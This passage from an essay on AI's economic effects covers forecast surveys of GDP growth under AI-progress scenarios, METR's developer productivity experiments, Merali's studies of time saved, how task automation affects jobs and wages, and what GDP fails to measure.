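Better benchmarks and robot tests should help settle the argument if it is about capability, but not if it is about how the economy responds to a given level of capability. The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two. Economists, AI experts and other groups forecast US growth, first unconditionally and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical work, and it counts as having a capability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person.

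| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even assuming it happens, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s is well below the rate in the fast Jones–Tonetti version, so weak links alone can't explain their caution. In their written answers, they most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, along with trade wars, an aging population and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the respondents who expected the fastest growth tended to emphasise scientific breakthroughs.

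Cunningham had argued that people disagree mainly about future capability, not about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from economists expecting different growth in the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% came from economists assigning different probabilities to the scenarios.

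The 0.3% is small partly because these economists expect similar growth in every scenario. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, raising the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 20% adds only 0.1 points to the overall forecast. For someone who expects 30% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, the same change adds 2.8 points. Disagreement about capability can therefore explain little of the difference among economists' forecasts but much of the difference between their forecasts and those of people who expect explosive growth. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the answers towards them. Respondents may also have pictured different levels of capability within the same scenario.

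Jones and Bayesian Investor disagree mostly about how soon machines will be able to do the last physical and interpersonal tasks. Many of the surveyed economists would still expect modest growth if machines could do most of those tasks. Elasticity matters most when machines can do much of the work but not all of it. For example, automating half of GDP raises output by 19% if the elasticity is 0.2 and doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5.

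### What experiments have measured

Economists can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring how much time AI saves. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Using AI made them 19% slower, although they believed it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). They mainly used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was near the top of METR's chart at the time. One likely reason for the slowdown is that the developers knew their code well. METR's time horizons compare AI with newcomers, who take much longer than the people who maintain a project.

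In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) reports raw speed-ups of 18% for developers who had taken part in the first study and 4% for new recruits, both with wide margins of error. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) puts the overall speed-up at 6%. It was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who benefited most.

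These figures are probably too low. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Some who did take part left out tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, according to METR's progress report from the same month. Others ran several agents at once, so the time from start to finish no longer measured the work a task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

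Even a reliable figure for time saved doesn't directly give a growth rate. If the whole software industry cut its costs by 18%, the cost-share rule would give a one-time gain of about 0.36% of GDP, since software is about 2% of the economy. The true effect could be larger, because many programmers work in other industries. Time saved can also overstate the value of the extra work, because people often use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

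The economist Ali Merali has linked time saved more directly to model progress. In a 2024 experiment, professional translators worked about 12% faster with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model. In a 2025 experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers used one of 13 models. Each year of model progress cut the time they took by about 8%, but the gains were smaller on tasks where the AI had to use tools over several steps.

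That 8% is a better starting point for a productivity forecast than the slope of METR's chart. At METR's rate for models since 2023, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. Merali estimated that continued progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years, or roughly 1.8% a year. The estimate assumes the relationship holds for future models and more of the economy. People worked alongside AI in both experiments, so the results may be a poor guide to agents that do a whole job alone.

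### Why jobs don't follow task counts

AI that can do 40% of an occupation's tasks will not necessarily eliminate 40% of its jobs, because employment also depends on how much people buy at the new price. Suppose AI cuts the labor in each set of accounts by 40%, and lower fees lead small firms to order 80% more. Total hours of work are then 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 times what they were, an 8% increase. If orders rise by only 20%, hours fall by 28%, even though AI does the same share of the tasks.

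Wages and employment also depend on which tasks AI takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson studied four decades of changes in US occupations. When automation removed the simpler tasks, as when computers took over accounting clerks' routine calculations, the remaining work required more expertise, so wages rose but fewer people were qualified to do it and employment fell. When automation removed the expert tasks, as it did for inventory clerks, more people could do the job, and employment rose while wages fell. Bookkeeping should follow the first pattern if AI does the routine matching in a reconciliation and leaves the suspicious payments to a person, and the second if AI handles the suspicious payments too and leaves someone to scan receipts.

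In a related argument about weak links, Jones says that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the remaining 25% becomes the bottleneck that employers pay for. He gives radiologists as an example, and contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages could fall because a self-driving car does the whole job. Automating the last 25% of tasks can therefore lower pay even if automating the first 75% raised it.

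Early data on jobs are mixed. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found a 13% relative drop in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar drop but couldn't link it to firms' adoption of AI, so something else may have caused it.

The economists in the Karger survey had views on which occupations would grow by 2030, but these had no visible relationship with a standard measure of how many tasks language models could speed up. If AI progress is rapid, they expect the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI and most of the rest of the decline to an aging population and other trends. But they expect unemployment of only 6%, because people who stop looking for work aren't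 counted as unemployed. The unemployment rate alone could therefore leave out much of the effect.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures what people and firms spend, adjusted for prices, and it can miss large changes in what technology does for them. Today's desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Part of the reason is weak links, the tasks that improve slowly and limit total output. Computing prices also fell so fast that information technology has stayed at around 3% to 4.5% of the economy since the mid-1980s.

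Suppose someone used to pay $200 for help with a tax return and now gets equally good help from AI for $10. That person is $190 better off, but the effect on real GDP depends on how statisticians classify the AI's help. If they treat it as the same service at a lower price, real GDP is unchanged. If they treat it as a different service, GDP falls by $190 until the person spends the money on something else.

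Better health may be the most important benefit that GDP leaves out. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-assisted research could give people several more decades of healthy life, and that this might matter more than economic growth. GDP would include what patients spent on treatment but not the value of the extra years. A cheap drug that replaced years of hospital care could even lower GDP.

GDP can also hide harm. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone hack the financial system long before AI has automated enough of the economy to raise growth much. GDP would fall if the attack stopped firms from working, but their spending on repairs would count towards GDP.
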